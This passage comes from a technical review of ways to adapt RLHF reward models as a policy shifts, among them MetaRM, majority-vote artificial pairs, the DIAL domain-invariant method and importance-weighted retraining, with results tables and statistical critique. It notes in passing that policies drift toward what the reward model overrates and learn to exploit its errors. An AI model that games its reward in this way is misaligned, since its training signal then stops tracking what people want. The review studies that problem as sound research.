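The policies improved for three or four rounds. With 100 prompts, the later falls in win rate are too small to distinguish from chance, but the rise in helpfulness losses from 2% to 12% is harder to attribute to chance. The *MetaRM* paper treats the declines as a limit of the method. It also reports that the best round beat ordinary PPO. This compares the best of several rounds with what appears to be a single PPO run, so some of the advantage may come from extra training and from choosing the best round.

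The adapted reward models were about as accurate as an ordinary one on the original validation pairs, so held-out accuracy didn't show the improvement or when it ended. In the fourth round, the reward kept rising while the policy's perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, began to fluctuate. Dou and colleagues still needed people or GPT-4 to judge when to stop.

### Treating the most common answer as the best

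A second approach derives the missing labels from the policy's own responses. Lang, Huang and Li (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, sample ten responses to each instruction and group those that mean the same thing. If the largest group is big enough, they take its highest-scoring response as the preferred one and a random response from outside the group as the rejected one. They add these artificial pairs to the human data, retrain the reward model, and retrain the policy from its starting point.

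This assumes that the most common answer is the best. If seven of ten responses name Canberra as the capital of Australia and three name Sydney, the resulting pair will be right, but if seven repeat a popular misconception, the reward model will learn to reward it. Many open-ended requests have no majority answer, so the size threshold excludes them.

Lang and colleagues also tried a version without artificial labels. It trains the reward model's internal representations of two responses to the same instruction to share information, on the assumption that both responses contain what matters for the task. This seems an odd choice for a reward model, which is meant to tell two such responses apart.

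People compared the trained policies with an older OpenAI model on 805 instructions. The policy won 55.1% of the time after ordinary PPO, 56.5% with the shared representations and 57.4% with the artificial pairs. The larger gain over ordinary PPO, 2.3 points, is only about one standard error, though simulated judges also favoured both versions over PPO on all three of the paper's benchmarks.

Ackermann and colleagues later got less favourable results with the artificial-pair method, using their own implementation because they found no public one. The method did worse than ordinary training in three of four settings, including both summarisation tests. Two good summaries of a post rarely say exactly the same thing, so the largest group may be a poor guide to quality. Differences in implementation could also explain the results.

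### Matching old and new responses

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) describes DIAL, a method for training a reward model on labelled pairs of one kind and unlabelled responses of another. DIAL adds a second output, called a critic, to the reward model. The critic learns to use the model's internal representations to tell the two kinds of text apart, while the model learns representations that make this as hard as possible. At the same time, the model trains on the labelled pairs with the usual pairwise loss. If the model succeeds, what it learns about good responses of the labelled kind should also apply to the unlabelled kind.

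This works only if the same qualities make a response good in both groups. Even then, making the groups look alike doesn't guarantee that good new responses end up near good old ones. The table compares DIAL with reward models trained only on the old labels and with those trained on labels for the new kind of text, averaging the published results in each setting.

| Labelled text → new text | Old labels only | DIAL | New labels |
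|---|---|---|---|
| English → Korean, Thai and Chinese | 62% | 66% | 66% |
| Polished → noisy internet text | 67% | 70% | 73% |
| Ten examples → the whole safety dataset | 84% | 92% | 100% |
| Short arguments → long essays (rank correlation) | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.86 |

DIAL did as well as new labels on translated text, where only the form of the content changes. On essays it closed only 14% of the gap. A policy that has learned a new behavior is probably closer to the essay case, since the old labels may contain no information about whether that behavior is good. The new text in these settings also stayed fixed, whereas a policy's outputs keep shifting during training toward whatever the reward model overrates.

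### Reweighting the old pairs

Ackermann and colleagues designed their importance weights, described earlier, for retraining the reward model on old pairs. They argue that a reward model can't match human preferences everywhere, so it should be most accurate where the policy now is. With unlimited data, the weighted loss would give the best available reward model for the current policy, and the ordinary loss the best one for the starting policy. The method needs old pairs that resemble the new responses, and few do once the policy has moved far.

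They tested the method with a gold reward model as the annotator and retrained the reward model after every 100,000 training samples. The method raised the win rate against reference responses in all six combinations of task and policy. On Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the win rate averaged over three seeds was 62.9% for PPO and 73.6% for the new method with three training stages, each with its own reward model.

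But the weights probably explain only part of this. To keep a few pairs from dominating, Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power 0.001 in their language experiments, so a pair that the current policy is $e^{50}$ times less likely to produce than the starting policy keeps about 95% of its weight. At each stage, they also measured the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one and reset the value function, PPO's running estimate of expected reward. They tested these changes separately on the summaries, with a single seed.

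| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with a reset value function | 60.0% |
| PPO with the KL penalty measured from the latest policy | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Changing the reference point of the KL penalty accounts for 7.9 of the 12.1 points gained. Weakening the KL penalty in ordinary PPO also helped, but less than the full method. The remaining 4.2 points are not much larger than the variation between seeds in the main experiment (standard deviations of about 2 to 3 points). Part of this remaining gain could also come from training a new reward model on nearly the same data, since its random errors would differ from those the policy had learned to exploit. Retraining with equal weights would test this.

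The method also needs the probability of each training response under the model that generated it. These probabilities are easy to get in the first round, when all the responses come from one known model. By the fourth round, the data contain responses from several policies, so a team that might use importance weights should save the probabilities when it samples the responses.

A team that can't afford thousands of new training labels can still test an adapted reward model on a few hundred. If the old and adapted models disagree on a fifth of 500 fresh pairs, a paired test has an 80% chance of detecting an accuracy gain of about 5.6 points. If no gain appears, the team has little reason to expect the adapted model to train a better policy and can add the 500 pairs to the next round's training data.
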